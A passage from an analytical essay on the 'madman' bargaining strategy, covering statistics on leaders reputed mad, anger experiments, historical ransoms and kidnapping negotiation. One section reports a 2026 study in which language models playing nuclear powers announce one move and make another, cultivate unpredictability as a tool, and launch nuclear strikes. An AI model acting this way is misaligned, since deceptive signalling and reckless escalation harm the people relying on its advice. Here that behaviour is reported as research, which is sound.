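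These precautions made little difference to the finding that leaders with a reputation for madness attract challenges. The finding also holds when reputation is measured as a ten-year average, which a single crisis affects less, though the yearly chance of a challenge then rises from 0.7 to about 4.3 per cent instead of 6. A reputation for resolve had no comparable effect, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect tough leaders getting into more disputes.

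But looking back one year does little to separate cause from effect when a conflict lasts several years. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked his forces the following January. Newspapers had plenty of reason to call him mad in the months between. Of the 20 observations with the most influence on the result about challenges, 12 involve Saddam and four involve Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader during the wars in Yugoslavia. No single observation has much effect on the result, but these cases show how a conflict could give a leader a reputation for madness.

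The coalition would probably have fought Saddam over Kuwait even if everyone had thought him sane. His invasion both worsened his reputation and prompted the attack, so counting adjectives cannot show how much the reputation contributed to the attack. The 2017 article raised the related difficulty that leaders who really are mad are likely to make strategic mistakes, so their failures may reflect poor decisions more than their opponents' beliefs. A sane leader who acted mad could avoid some of those mistakes.

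The statistics therefore describe leaders with a reputation for madness better than they predict what would happen to a calm leader who acquired one. They still make it hard to believe that a strong reputation for madness does much to protect a leader from challenges, because some sign of that protection should appear among leaders with that reputation.

### Nonaggression pacts

Leaders with stronger reputations for madness on the same scores were also more likely to sign nonaggression pacts, in which each side promises not to attack the other. From 1986 to 2010, the estimated chance that two states would sign one in a given year was 0.23 per cent without a leader reputed to be mad, 0.29 per cent with one who had a slight reputation for madness, and 1.02 per cent with one who had a strong reputation.

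One reading is that neighbours are afraid. A small state may not be able to defend itself against a leader who seems capable of anything, and an alliance against him is expensive and may provoke him. A non-aggression pact costs less and at least gives it more time. Poland signed one with Hitler in 1934, and Saudi Arabia signed one with Saddam Hussein in 1989.

The other is that the leader himself wants to repair some of the damage. Sanctions and suspicion can leave a mad leader isolated. North Korea was short of food and energy when it signed a nonaggression agreement with South Korea in 1991. By making peace in some places, a leader might keep the useful part of his reputation while making concessions to him seem less pointless.

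Both sides have to sign, so the number of pacts does not show which side wanted them more. A strong reputation has less effect at greater distances, which fits either explanation, because a nearby leader is more frightening and also has more to gain from calming his neighbours. The effect is also weaker when the threatened state has more allies. This favours the explanation that states seek pacts out of fear, because a state with many allies has less need of the leader's promise, whereas a leader trying to escape isolation should be at least as keen to win over such a state.

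Reputedly mad leaders also signed more mutual defence treaties, which neither account easily explains. Some governments may have sided with them in the hope of sharing their gains. Fear of a leader does not show that he can coerce anyone, because a frightened neighbour that signs a nonaggression pact with him gets the promise it wanted and gives only the same promise in return.

### Mad leaders under sanctions

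A reputation for madness might also help a leader resist someone else's demands. Li (2025), in *Understanding the effect of madman leaders on economic sanctions*, examines American, UN and European Union sanctions from 1989 onwards and argues that leaders with this reputation are less likely to comply, partly because they want to keep it. The reasoning resembles Abreu and Gul's model, in which a bargainer who pretends to be stubborn reveals the pretence if he makes one reasonable offer.

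If Li is right, a reputation for madness may discourage some governments from imposing sanctions that they expect to fail. But a sane leader who has spent years seeming mad may have to either reject a settlement he would like, which keeps his country under sanctions, or accept it and lose whatever the act had gained him. Resisting sanctions this way also differs from feigning indifference, because a leader can seem too erratic to bargain with even when everyone knows how much the sanctions hurt.

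### What a survey can isolate

Survey experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect by using an invented leader. Participants read about an imaginary or simplified crisis, and a randomly chosen group also reads that the leader seems mad. The groups are otherwise alike, so any large difference in their answers must come from that description. The researcher can keep the leader's conduct the same for everyone, which separates the effect of his reputation from the effect of his conduct.

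Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, reports five survey experiments. He found that apparent madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries and significant disadvantages at home. In some circumstances, members of the public were more willing to concede to a leader who seemed erratic. Schwartz considers this clearer support for the madman strategy than most earlier research found, and argues that earlier work underestimated the strategy's benefits abroad.

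One likely reason for the difference is that an experiment can isolate the effect of a reputation for madness. In the statistics, a leader with a strong reputation might also have invaded a neighbour, built chemical weapons or wrecked his economy, all of which give other states reasons to oppose him. A participant who reads two versions of the same threat has no such extra reasons, so the experiment tests only whether madness makes the threat more frightening.

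The experiments also measure the value of a reputation that the leader already has, since the researcher tells participants that the leader seems mad. Nixon had to create that impression himself, and he achieved little in a year of trying. Participants usually have no reason to suspect a trick, so a survey that simply describes a leader as mad leaves out most of the discounting in Acharya and Grillo's model.

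McManus has since carried out a survey and survey experiments of her own, which were to be the focus of a talk described in CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*. In the talk's abstract, which has the same title, McManus (2025) accepts that perceived madness makes threats more credible but adds that it makes promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong. Her surveys and Schwartz's therefore agree on the first half of Ellsberg's argument. This is consistent with the earlier statistics, because a credible threat can still fail if the target doesn't trust that complying will bring peace.

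### Real stakes and controlled conditions

Survey participants have nothing of their own at stake, so they may say they would give in to a threat of nuclear war, or that they would stand firm because it sounds brave. A real government has intelligence reports, allies to consult and weeks to argue, and it has to live with the precedent if it concedes. An average of survey answers would also hide disagreements like the one between the British and the Americans over Khrushchev's ultimatum.

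Governments in the statistical data were deciding about real wars, but they chose whom to threaten and when. The most successful threats may never have entered the records. If a target gives way after a private warning, before anyone moves troops or makes a public threat, there is no dispute to count. The data also leave out economic threats, so they would not include negotiations like Trump's over tariffs even if they extended to 2025.

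A leader whose threats are more frightening may also ask for more. Suppose a calm leader demands something worth 10 and gets it half the time, while a leader who seems mad demands something worth 20 and gets it 40 per cent of the time. The second leader gains more on average, 8 against 5, but would look like the worse bargainer in a table of successes and failures. Experiments can prevent this by giving both leaders the same demand, so this is another reason to expect them to find more support for the strategy.

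Neither method can settle the matter alone. The surveys are better evidence that seeming mad can make a particular threat more believable. The statistics are more useful for studying the longer-term effects of being known as a madman, because other governments had years to respond and could start disputes of their own. A survey that ends when the participant answers one threat cannot show whether he would later arm himself, look for allies or strike first.

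### The cost at home

Voters can hear the threats a leader makes to foreign governments, and they may dislike having someone in office who seems ready to start a ruinous war. Schwartz found that the political damage at home from seeming mad could make that reputation less effective abroad. The leader therefore has to frighten foreign governments without alarming voters.

Disapproval can weaken the threat itself if the leader needs other people's help to carry it out. Suppose a target will give in if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance of war, and the leader seems mad enough to make that chance 15 per cent. If the target also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the legislature, the generals or public opposition will stop him, the risk falls to 9 per cent and the target refuses, even though it still believes he is mad.

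A leader who feigns madness may try to protect himself by reassuring his own voters that he is only bargaining, but foreign governments will hear that too. He can also hide the display from the public, as Nixon did with the nuclear alert of 1969, but then the intended audience may miss it too. An unpopular leader also gives his target a reason to wait, since the next election may remove him and his demands.

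Domestic opposition could occasionally make a leader's threat more credible. If he carries on with it while his poll ratings collapse, he may look even more reckless, and a foreign government might reasonably conclude that nothing will restrain him. This would work best for a leader who does not need the legislature's consent and will not face the voters soon. For most elected leaders, losing support at home probably limits what they can do more than it convinces anyone of their resolve.

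Dictators have less to fear from voters, but they depend on generals, ministers and party officials who could overthrow them. Kim, Ishiyama and Breuning (2026), in *Madness as Strategy?*, found that autocrats with a reputation for madness are more likely to purge such people violently, after allowing for political institutions, economic conditions and changes of leadership. The link is mostly short-term, and it is stronger for leaders with military backgrounds and weaker for those who have been in power longer.

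They interpret the reputation as a strategic signal that shapes costly acts of coercion. The order of events is again uncertain, since journalists may call a ruler mad because he had his ministers shot. But the reputation could also lead to a purge by frightening officials. Those who think their leader might do anything have a motive to remove him before he turns on them. If he suspects this, he has a motive to strike first, whether he is mad or only pretending.

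## Bargaining experiments with people and with language models

Participants in a bargaining experiment negotiate with someone, sometimes for money, so researchers can count what they give up rather than rely on what they say they would do, as in a survey. Few people could act insane convincingly in a laboratory, so psychologists have mostly studied anger and sudden changes of mood. An angry negotiator may seem ready to wreck a deal that would benefit him too, which makes him a mild version of Ellsberg's mad blackmailer. A 2026 experiment came closer to Ellsberg's subject by having language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the leaders of nuclear powers.

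### Why anger wins concessions

In a common version of the anger experiment, a student bargains over a mobile phone contract by exchanging messages with what is really a computer program. Some students receive angry remarks and others receive neutral or friendly ones. The psychologist Gerben Van Kleef and two colleagues found in 2004 that students conceded more to the angry program. According to *Tactical Anger in Negotiation* (Jang and Bottom, 2022), people concede because they think an angry opponent has reached his limit. A 2015 review of 142 studies by Hajo Adam and Jeanne Brett found the effect consistently in tasks where the two sides had reasons both to compete and to cooperate.

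Anger works less well on people who can do without the deal. Sinaceur and Tiedens (2006), in *Get mad and get more than even*, predicted that anger would help a negotiator only if the other side had poor alternatives. In one experiment, participants read about a negotiator who was or wasn't angry. In the other, pairs negotiated face to face after one member of each pair was advised to show anger or no emotion. In both, people with poor alternatives conceded more to an angry negotiator. The face-to-face results suggested that they did so because angry negotiators seemed tougher.

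Ellsberg's critical risk explains why alternatives matter. Suppose a buyer values a deal at 80 on her own terms and at 60 if she concedes, and gets nothing without a deal. Her critical risk is 20/80, or 25 per cent, so she should concede to a seller who seems 30 per cent likely to storm out. If she has another offer worth 50, she would lose much less from a walkout. Her critical risk rises to 20/30, or 67 per cent, so she should no longer concede to the same seller.

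Anger can backfire on a negotiator who cannot do much harm. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but Van Dijk, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) changed the rules for some players so that a rejection cost the proposer very little. Angry players then received low offers, apparently because their anger annoyed proposers who had no reason to fear it. Van Kleef and Côté (2007), in *Expressing anger in conflict*, also found that opponents may demand more from an angry person who has less power than they do.

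These results don't necessarily contradict McManus's statistics, in which a slight reputation for madness helped mainly the weaker challengers. Power in the ultimatum game is the ability to hurt the other player by refusing, and a country with a small army may still have that power if it can close a shipping lane or shell a neighbour's capital.

The effect also depends on whether people think anger is acceptable. In research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Cultural Reactions to Anger Expression can Affect Negotiation Outcomes*, Asian and Asian American participants conceded less to an angry opponent than to an unemotional one. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand whether showing anger was acceptable. Asian and Asian American participants then conceded more to anger if they had heard that it was acceptable, and European Americans were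 less likely to concede if they had heard that it wasn't. Adam, who worked on the study, thought that people may want to punish an opponent for behaving inappropriately. The amount of anger matters too. Adam and Brett found that some anger worked better than none but that too much caused problems, according to Rice Business' *When Is Anger Persuasive, And When Is It Just Off-Putting?*

Anger may not add much to an ordinary threat. Margaret Neale, a negotiation researcher at Stanford, compared the two in experiments with Marwan Sinaceur and others. She told Krakovsky (2012) that anger "isn't as effective as a simple threat" in getting people to concede. Anger may therefore work mainly because it implies a threat, which a calm person can make directly.

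### Sudden changes of mood

*The advantages of being unpredictable* (Sinaceur, Adam and colleagues, 2013) is the closest laboratory test of unpredictability. It reports three experiments comparing negotiators who kept changing their mood with negotiators who showed the same emotion throughout. In the first, pairs of people negotiated face to face, and one member of each pair either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. In the second, participants received messages from a simulated opponent that were all angry, all happy or a mixture. In the third, they read about a negotiator who either stayed angry or alternated between anger and disappointment.

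In all three experiments, participants made larger concessions to the changeable negotiator because they felt less in control of the outcome. According to Rice University's business school, where Adam used to teach, the face-to-face negotiations had management students discuss a business venture, including how to share its profits and where to put its factories. The changeable negotiators followed a script that varied their emotions but not their proposals, so their partners could not have been responding to better or worse offers. In the second experiment, a negotiator who had switched between emotions did better by ending on a negative note than on a cheerful one.

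Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer frightens a target because he might do something terrible, whereas these negotiators changed only their tone. Feeling a loss of control might still make people overestimate the danger of refusing, or it might just make them want the conversation to end. The experiments mostly compared changes in tone with steady anger, so they do not show how much a calm negotiator would gain by becoming moody. The researchers also cautioned that the tactic might not work in longer dealings or against someone with an attractive offer elsewhere.

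The negotiators who followed a script succeeded even though they were only acting. Participants in the third experiment also believed the changing emotions were real. But *Emotion in Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, advises against copying the scripted negotiators, because nobody has established whether pretending to be unpredictable helps or hurts. The results of faking anger seem to justify this caution.

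### Faking anger

People exaggerate their anger when they can gain from it. Andrade and Ho (2009) gave one player in each pair $10 to divide as he liked, and all of these players kept the larger share. The second player then rated his anger from 0 to 100. Next, the same pairs played the ultimatum game for another $10. Before the offer, the second player rated his anger again, and half of these players knew that the proposer would see the new rating. Those players gave higher ratings than before, and angrier ratings brought them better offers, according to innovations report's *Don’t Worry, be Angry*.

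Once proposers realised that their partners could exaggerate their ratings, they ignored the ratings completely and the advantage disappeared. Acharya and Grillo's model predicts similar discounting when leaders act crazy. A government that has heard of the madman theory has at least as much reason to be suspicious as the proposers did.

Anger may have been popular in that experiment because players had no other way to complain. In *Communication of anger versus disappointment in bargaining*, van Dijk, van Beest and colleagues (2018) let 39 students in Leiden report both anger and disappointment after an opponent offered them 20 chips out of 100. The students first gave private ratings, then ratings they knew the opponent would read. Average reported anger hardly changed (40 privately, 38 publicly), but reported disappointment rose from 60 to 74. Many people who want a better deal apparently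 prefer to show disappointment, which is less confrontational than anger and can make an opponent feel guilty without provoking him.

Faking anger can leave a negotiator worse off than showing no emotion. Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, distinguished surface acting, in which negotiators show anger they don't feel, from deep acting, in which they make themselves feel it. Opponents demanded more from surface actors than from unemotional negotiators, both face to face and by video, because they trusted surface actors less. They demanded less from deep actors, because deep actors seemed tougher. In the video experiment, participants selling a used car asked the highest price from the buyer who faked anger and the lowest from the buyer who really felt angry, according to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*.

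Schelling suggested that a thirst for revenge is most useful to people who really feel it. The deep actors partly met this condition by making themselves really angry. A leader who did the same would be harder to catch out, but he would have to make decisions while angry.

Feigned anger can also damage a relationship after the deal. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four studies in which feigned anger brought little immediate benefit and did lasting harm, which the paper calls "blowback". The pretence made the other person genuinely angry, and both sides ended up trusting each other less.

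Jang and Bottom tested faked anger by having 66 buyer-seller pairs negotiate over software by instant message. Each person could earn up to $11.50, depending on the terms. The researchers told some buyers that their company had found anger effective, urged them to send angry messages, and offered them up to $2.50 if the seller rated them as angry. Eleven of the 37 buyers told to act angry earned none of this bonus, although almost everyone told to stay neutral earned a bonus for doing so. The buyers with angry instructions won no better terms than the neutral ones, and neither did the buyers who seemed angriest.

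The seller then decided in private how much effort to put into the software. More effort raised the chance of a good product from 50 per cent to as much as 80 per cent, but the seller had to pay for it. Sellers who saw more anger in the buyer thought he cared less about their interests, and they put in less effort. This finding is weaker than the one about terms, because the instruction to act angry had no significant effect on effort by itself. Sellers who disliked a buyer for another reason may have rated him as angrier.

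Most people seem to dislike faking anger. In another of Jang and Bottom's studies, 125 students chose between imaginary negotiations that differed in their messages and payoffs. Their choices implied that sending an angry message was as bad as losing about 27,000 points, even though the issue they were bargaining over was worth at most 15,000. The researchers also asked 110 adults to recall a real negotiation. At least half had not faked any anger, and those who had faked it reported no more success than the others. Political leaders may be less reluctant, but they often rely on diplomats to deliver their threats, and a nervous or cautious messenger can weaken the act, as Kissinger's assurances to Dobrynin in 1969 show.

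### Copying a stubborn computer

In Abreu and Gul's model, a rational bargainer gains by imitating someone who never concedes. Embrey and colleagues tested the model by adding stubborn computer players to a bargaining game, so that participants could not be sure whether an opponent would concede. Some participants did imitate the computer players' demands, while others opened with a demand modest enough to satisfy a stubborn opponent.

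The imitators made aggressive demands more often than the theory predicts, and their disputes lasted longer. A pretence of stubbornness can fool an opponent and still lose money for both players. In the earlier example, where two players each demand 60 cents of a dollar and each has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn, delay costs them a total of 20 cents. If both gave way only half as fast as the theory predicts, the loss would rise to about 33 cents.

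A later experiment by Malik, Mihm and colleagues, in *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, used the same theory and added players who never backed down. It also found that participants imitated these players. Men did so more than women when participants did not know each other's gender, but the difference disappeared when they did know. Pairs of men took longer to agree than other pairs.

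In both experiments, the researchers supplied the genuinely stubborn players that the models assume exist. Embrey and colleagues concluded that the model is most useful where the source of stubborn behaviour is well established. In a real crisis, the two governments may disagree about how common fanatics are, and each may expect the other to concede first.

### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

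Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, built a game in which language models lead two rival nuclear powers. For *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he ran 21 games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a fear of surprise attack. Twelve games had a deadline.

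Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then issued a signal announcing its next action, and separately chose the action itself. The options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted at the same time. Because signals and actions could differ, Payne could measure how often each model did what it had announced.

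Gemini came closest to a madman strategy. It referred to unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Its private reasoning in one game included the sentence "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. Its actions matched its signals only half the time, compared with 72 to 75 per cent for the other two. Its opponents rated its recent signals as highly credible only 21 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for Claude and GPT-5.2.

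Gemini won only 4 of its 12 games against the other models, while GPT-5.2 won 6 and Claude won 8. Claude also misled its opponents, but more selectively. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its actions. Opponents could see this pattern in the record of earlier turns, but they did not adapt to it.

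Claude's success fits McManus's view that it is better to seem dangerous in certain circumstances than all the time, but the evidence is thin. Claude and Gemini each won three games and lost three against GPT-5.2, so their records differ only because Claude won five of the six games they played against each other. Two equally good players would produce a result at least that lopsided about 22 per cent of the time.

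GPT-5.2 had the opposite reputation from Gemini. In games without a deadline, it announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, often by suddenly escalating at the end. In one of these games, Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the final turn because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened, but GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes. This shows that a reputation can badly mislead when the situation changes, but it is not a success for coercion, because Gemini could not have conceded to avoid an attack it did not expect.

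### Why the models did not back down

Nuclear threats seldom worked in these games. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts, threats and attacks, after which he could observe the opponent's response. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after only 18 per cent of those at the level where nuclear weapons came into use. The few threats that deterred opponents came from players who had already shown that they would carry them out. When opponents de-escalated, they only reduced their violence. No model in the tournament chose any of the eight concessions on the list of actions, which ranged from a small gesture to complete surrender.

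The 25 per cent figure alone does not show how well nuclear threats worked. They had no effect if opponents de-escalated just as often after conventional actions, but a large one if opponents almost never did so. The rules also discouraged concessions. Whichever side acted more aggressively in a turn generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The game could end in victory, surrender, mutual destruction or a time limit, but the rules did not provide for a compromise that would leave both sides better off. In Ellsberg's terms, complying was worth very little, so the critical risk was high.

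The timing of the signals weakened threats further. A model learned of its opponent's announcement only after both had acted, so the announcement could not change the other side's action on the same turn. A real threatener speaks first and gives the target time to decide. The models could also make conditional statements about the future, which might affect later turns, but an opponent could weigh these against the record of what each side had done.

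### How much of the madness was in the script

Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union between about 1958 and 1962, and gave each model a description of the leader it was playing. State Beta's leader, who resembles Khrushchev, was experienced, had a high tolerance for risk, and was known for "unpredictable behavior that keeps adversaries guessing". The other side's intelligence briefing described him as erratic. A model playing Beta therefore started with a reputation for unpredictability and played a leader who enjoyed using it.

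This could account for some of the talk about madness. Payne illustrates Gemini's use of the idea with several quotations, but according to his own footnote, one of them came from Claude, which was playing Beta's leader in a game against itself. In another quotation, Gemini separates its image of "unpredictable bravado" from the practical needs of State Beta, so it was also playing Beta's leader.

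Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive style in both. In one example that supports him, Gemini was playing against itself as the more cautious country, State Alpha, when an accident made one of its moves more aggressive than intended. It decided to exploit the "madman" impression this had made on Beta. Comparing all of Gemini's turns as Alpha with its turns as Beta would show how much of the 29 per cent came from the script.

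Accidents like that one were part of the design. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more aggressive than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move was told it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. The accidents resemble Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, except that the players did not always seem to treat the chance as a reason for caution and sometimes tried to profit from an accident.

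An earlier study suggests that the models' styles were not limited to this game. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. According to Payne, who summarises nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who cheated. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly against hostile opponents, and Claude was more flexible. Toughness therefore helped Google's model against trusting opponents, though the study tested real rather than feigned toughness.

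Payne also cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly influenced them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since Payne's tournament, which may behave differently. Payne considered 21 games too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence.

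### From small stakes to real threats

Small stakes probably make anger look more effective than it is. Jang and Bottom report that only 6 per cent of the studies in Adam and Brett's review tied payment directly to the bargaining outcome. Many gave course credit or points with almost no cash value, so a student could end an unpleasant conversation by giving up something of little value. In the study of imaginary negotiations, students disliked receiving an angry message about as much as losing 11,500 points, so conceding could be a sensible way to stop the messages. Points mattered much more to the students when they could exchange them for money.

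Small stakes also prevent a fair test of Ellsberg's main argument. Suppose the proposer in a $10 ultimatum game can keep $7 by making a low offer or $5 by making a fair one. His critical risk is 2/7, or 29 per cent, so an angry opponent must seem more than 29 per cent likely to reject the low offer before the fair one becomes the better choice. Ellsberg's blackmailer needs to seem only 1 per cent likely to start a war, because war would be so terrible. No ethical experiment can expose participants to even a small chance of ruin, and people might be less calm about the risk of losing a city than about the risk of losing $7.

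Most participants are also strangers who will never meet again. Ho compared the experiment he ran with Andrade to an anonymous sale on eBay, and warned that repeated faking might not work as well. Governments know much more about each other and can compare a leader's outbursts with years of conduct. This should make an act harder to sustain, as Nixon found with Dobrynin. However, a leader can also make his recklessness more believable by doing things no student can, such as sending troops or starting a smaller war.

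In the laboratory, a buyer can easily trust that an angry seller will leave her alone once she has paid, because he cannot return the next day to demand more or harm her. If she refuses him, she usually loses only the deal. These experiments can therefore support the claim that apparent recklessness makes a threat more frightening, but they cannot test McManus's worry that it also makes a promise of peace less believable.

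Simulations with language models could fill some of these gaps. A researcher could run thousands of games, randomly assign the same model to play a calm or an erratic leader, and change the rules to allow compromises and broken promises. That would separate the effect of a leader's reputation from the player's skill, which is almost impossible to do with historical records. The results would apply most directly to disputes in which AI systems advise or negotiate. They would be a less reliable guide to human leaders, because a madman strategy works by frightening people. Payne suggests the models may have used nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

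## Hiding how much one cares in ransom and market bargaining

A negotiator can gain by seeming angry enough to wreck a deal, but also by seeming not to want it much. The American sociologist Willard Waller described this second advantage in a 1938 book about courtship and family life. According to his principle of least interest, whoever cares less about keeping a relationship going can set its terms. If a separation would break one lover's heart and merely inconvenience the other, the first will put up with a lot to prevent it.

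The principle gives people a reason to hide how much they care, but it doesn't show that hiding works. Evidence that it works is easy to misread because several other things look like feigned indifference. Someone with a good alternative, such as a second job offer, can walk away without pretending. A patient person may want something badly but not mind waiting for it. A government that publicly refuses to negotiate with kidnappers is claiming that it won't pay however much it cares about the hostages, not that it is indifferent to them. Unlike these, feigned indifference works only if the other side is wrong about what someone values.

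### Captives in Algiers

The best evidence comes from ransoms paid to the Barbary pirates of North Africa, who by one estimate enslaved more than a million people between 1530 and 1780. Spanish families usually gave ransom money to one of two Catholic orders, which sent teams to Algiers to buy captives from their owners. *Pirates of the Mediterranean* (Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy, 2018) uses the account books of 22 of these missions between 1575 and 1692, covering 4,680 captives. One entry from 1667 concerns Juan Antonio Sandier of Valladolid, who was 41 and had been captive for 15 months. His ransom cost 160 pesos, of which his family or friends paid 50.

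Owners wanted to know what each captive was worth to people at home. They inspected captives' bodies and belongings for signs of rank, and rewarded other captives for pointing out the important ones. The Spanish teams tried to hide which captives they had come for. They wrote down as many captives' names as they could, partly for this reason, and had instructions to delay and "pretend to not be interested" in those they most wanted. Sometimes they did leave people behind. On one mission in the late sixteenth century, the scribe noted that the team had not bought certain captives, although their families had sent money, because the prices were "too high".

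Delay could persuade an owner that a buyer cares less about a captive, because a buyer who cares more loses more by waiting. Suppose a family would pay up to 200 pesos for a son and expects the price to fall to 100 by the next mission. If the delay makes that bargain worth only 80 per cent as much to them, waiting is worth 0.8 × (200 − 100), or 80 pesos, so they will pay up to 120 now. A family that would pay at most 100 refuses a price of 120 and waits. When a buyer refuses, the owner can therefore infer that the captive is probably worth less to the buyer than he had hoped, and he lowers his price. The first family also benefits, even if it never waits, because the owner can't charge it more than 120 without making it hold out like the second family.

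### How much delay saved

Ransoms were about 1 per cent lower for each extra year a captive had been held. But this comparison could understate the effect of delay, because captives whose owners asked too much would be both expensive and slow to sell. Ambrus and colleagues therefore looked for delays unrelated to how much anyone valued the captive. News and money travelled slowly in Spain, probably at no more than 13 kilometres a day, so a family far from the main ports and the orders' bases took longer to get its money to Algiers. Counting only the delay that distance explained, Ambrus and colleagues found that another year in captivity lowered the ransom by about 8 per cent, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 per cent.

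Age explains little of the fall in price, since captives who were a year older when captured cost only about 1 per cent less. Owners also generally looked after captives they hoped to sell. Most of the fall therefore seems to reflect what owners inferred from the delay, although captivity may also have worn people out faster than ordinary ageing.

This is close to a test of successful feigned indifference, although the families weren't pretending. Among captives whose families had sent money, those from remote towns had been sent as much as the rest, so their families presumably cared as much. Owners still sold them for less, apparently because they took a late payment for a reluctant one. This was a reasonable mistake, because most captives had been sent no family money and an owner couldn't be sure which ones had.

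However, when a family sent 1 per cent more money, the ransom was on average 0.5 per cent higher, so owners could guess part of what the teams were hiding, perhaps from signs of rank. Economists have also struggled to find the effect of delay elsewhere. Ambrus and colleagues cite David Card's study of Canadian wage contracts from 1964 to 1985, which found almost no relationship between how long negotiations lasted and the wage agreed.

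### What the captives paid

Missions reached Algiers about once every three years. A team that passed over a captive priced at 160 pesos could expect to pay about 125 on the next mission, saving about 35 pesos but leaving the captive in slavery for about three more years.

Ambrus and colleagues also fitted a bargaining model to the prices and to the number of missions each captive missed. In the model, owners first ask for about 65 per cent of what a typical buyer would pay and come down to about 50 per cent by their third offer. Buyers accept the first offer 43 per cent of the time. In another 31 per cent of cases the money has not arrived yet, and in the remaining 26 per cent the buyers choose to wait. The Spanish get 54 per cent of the gains from trade and the owners get 32 per cent, while delay destroys the other 14 per cent.

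That 14 per cent leaves out much of what the captives suffered. The model measures losses by what rescuers were willing to pay, so a captive's misery counts only as far as it lowered that sum. Captives who died before anyone ransomed them do not appear in the data. A team could spend what it saved on freeing someone else, but that did not help the captive it left behind.

Hiding how much one cares also seems to work less well when many things are at stake together. By the model's estimates, owners' share of the gains would have risen from about 32 to 43 per cent if they had sold captives in random groups of ten, because a group's value is easier to guess than one person's. A threatener who can put many valued things into a single demand may have the same advantage.

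### Pleading poverty to kidnappers

Modern kidnappers also have to find out what a hostage is worth. In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, the economist Anja Shortland, who has written a book on the trade, explains that a quick and generous offer is a mistake. Kidnappers with time to spare open with an enormous demand and revise it according to the response. If the family offers a million dollars straight away, the kidnappers conclude that the family has a lot more.

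Some call the bargaining that follows "wringing the towel dry." The kidnappers keep making horrendous threats until holding the hostage longer would cost them more than they expect to gain from the next increase in the offer. Shortland argues that because the family will have to endure these threats whatever it pays, it can set a limit below what it could afford and hide that it could pay more. Families that stick to their limit often pay a small fraction of the first demand.

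A family in this position pretends that it has no more money. Pretending to be indifferent to the hostage would also lower the kidnappers' estimate of what they can get, but few kidnappers would believe it when the family's affection is obvious. Professional advisers therefore prefer a fairly poor party, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary of the employer, to front the talks, according to Intersec (2019). Companies keep kidnap insurance secret from their own employees for the same reason.

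The pattern of offers can support a bargainer's claim to have little more to offer. *The impact of concession patterns on negotiations* (2021) reports seven studies with 2,311 participants. When a negotiator's concessions kept shrinking, as when a price goes from $1,500 to $1,210, $1,180 and $1,170, people thought he was near his limit and made less ambitious counteroffers. Most negotiators do not naturally make concessions this way. A family negotiating a ransom could copy the pattern by raising its offers in smaller and smaller steps, even if it had plenty of money left.

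But kidnappers also want to see the family suffer before they believe that the money has run out. Shortland's chapter *The Price of a Life* describes the "psychologically costly signals" that convince them. The family has to keep refusing while someone threatens a person it loves. It may also come to suspect that its own negotiator is saving money at the hostage's expense. Shortland considers this suspicion mistaken, because kidnappers release a hostage only when they think they have got all they can. Managing the suspicion is still an important part of the negotiator's job.

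Families are tempted to settle early partly because most of the harm from doing so falls on other people. A few unusually high ransoms in Somalia helped turn occasional hijackings into a threat to world trade. Shortland's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016) describes how about 20 insurance firms at Lloyd's of London follow common rules for ransom talks, and how Lloyd's can expel a firm that breaks them. A family hopes never to go through such talks again, but these insurers expect many more, much as the chain store that fights its early rivals expects to face others.

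Holding out is not always associated with a lower price. *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates* (De Groot, Rablen and Shortland, 2012) studied 179 hijackings and found that ransoms were low after short talks and after very long ones, and highest in between. According to Nautilus' *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate* (2014), pirates who were organised enough to wait got more than opportunistic amateurs, so some of the quick, low settlements may reflect pirates in a hurry. Unlike the Barbary study, the Somali study did not isolate delays unrelated to the ship or the pirates, so it is weaker evidence of how delay itself affects the price.

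### Ransomware victims with and without backups

Criminals who encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment for the key face a similar guessing problem. In *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025) examined 481 attacks from police and company records and 237 negotiation chats. In chats of ten messages or fewer, no victim got a discount or paid. In chats of more than 100 messages, 86 per cent of victims got a discount and about 45 per cent paid.

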